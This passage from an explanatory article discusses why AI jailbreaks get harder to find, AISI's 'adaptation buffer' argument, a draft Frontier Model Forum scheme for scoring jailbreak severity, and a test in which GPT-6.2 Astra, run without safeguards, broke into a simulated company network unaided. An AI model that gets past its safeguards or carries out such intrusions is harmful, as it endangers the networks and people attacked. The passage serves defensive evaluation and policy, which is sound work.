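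But finding a jailbreak probably gets harder for a different reason than finding a software bug does. Patching removes a bug, and a fuzzer needs more work to find the next one because the easy bugs have run out. The model results don't suggest that jailbreaks are running out. Instead, the attacker must get past more barriers at once, and the developer must maintain them in every new model. If a company weakens a filter because it blocks too many legitimate users, old jailbreaks may work again, much as the OpenSSH bug returned when an edit removed part of its fix.

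AISI argues that making models harder to break is still worthwhile. Cheaper models with the same abilities eventually appear, some of them without safeguards, so strong defences on the leading models mainly give governments and companies time to prepare. The institute calls this interval an adaptation buffer.

According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks in late 2026. The system is modelled on the severity scores for software vulnerabilities. It gives a jailbreak zero to three points each for how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Developers could use these scores to decide which repairs to make first. A repair that leaves a jailbreak possible but hard to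 find still counts as an improvement under this system.

Whether an attack takes enough effort depends on what the attacker gains from it, and that has been rising too. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, broke through a simulated company network in just over five hours without human help. AISI, which had taken five months to build the test, ran the model without the safeguards that normally stop it from assisting in attacks. Seven hours of expert work is a modest effort for access to that ability.
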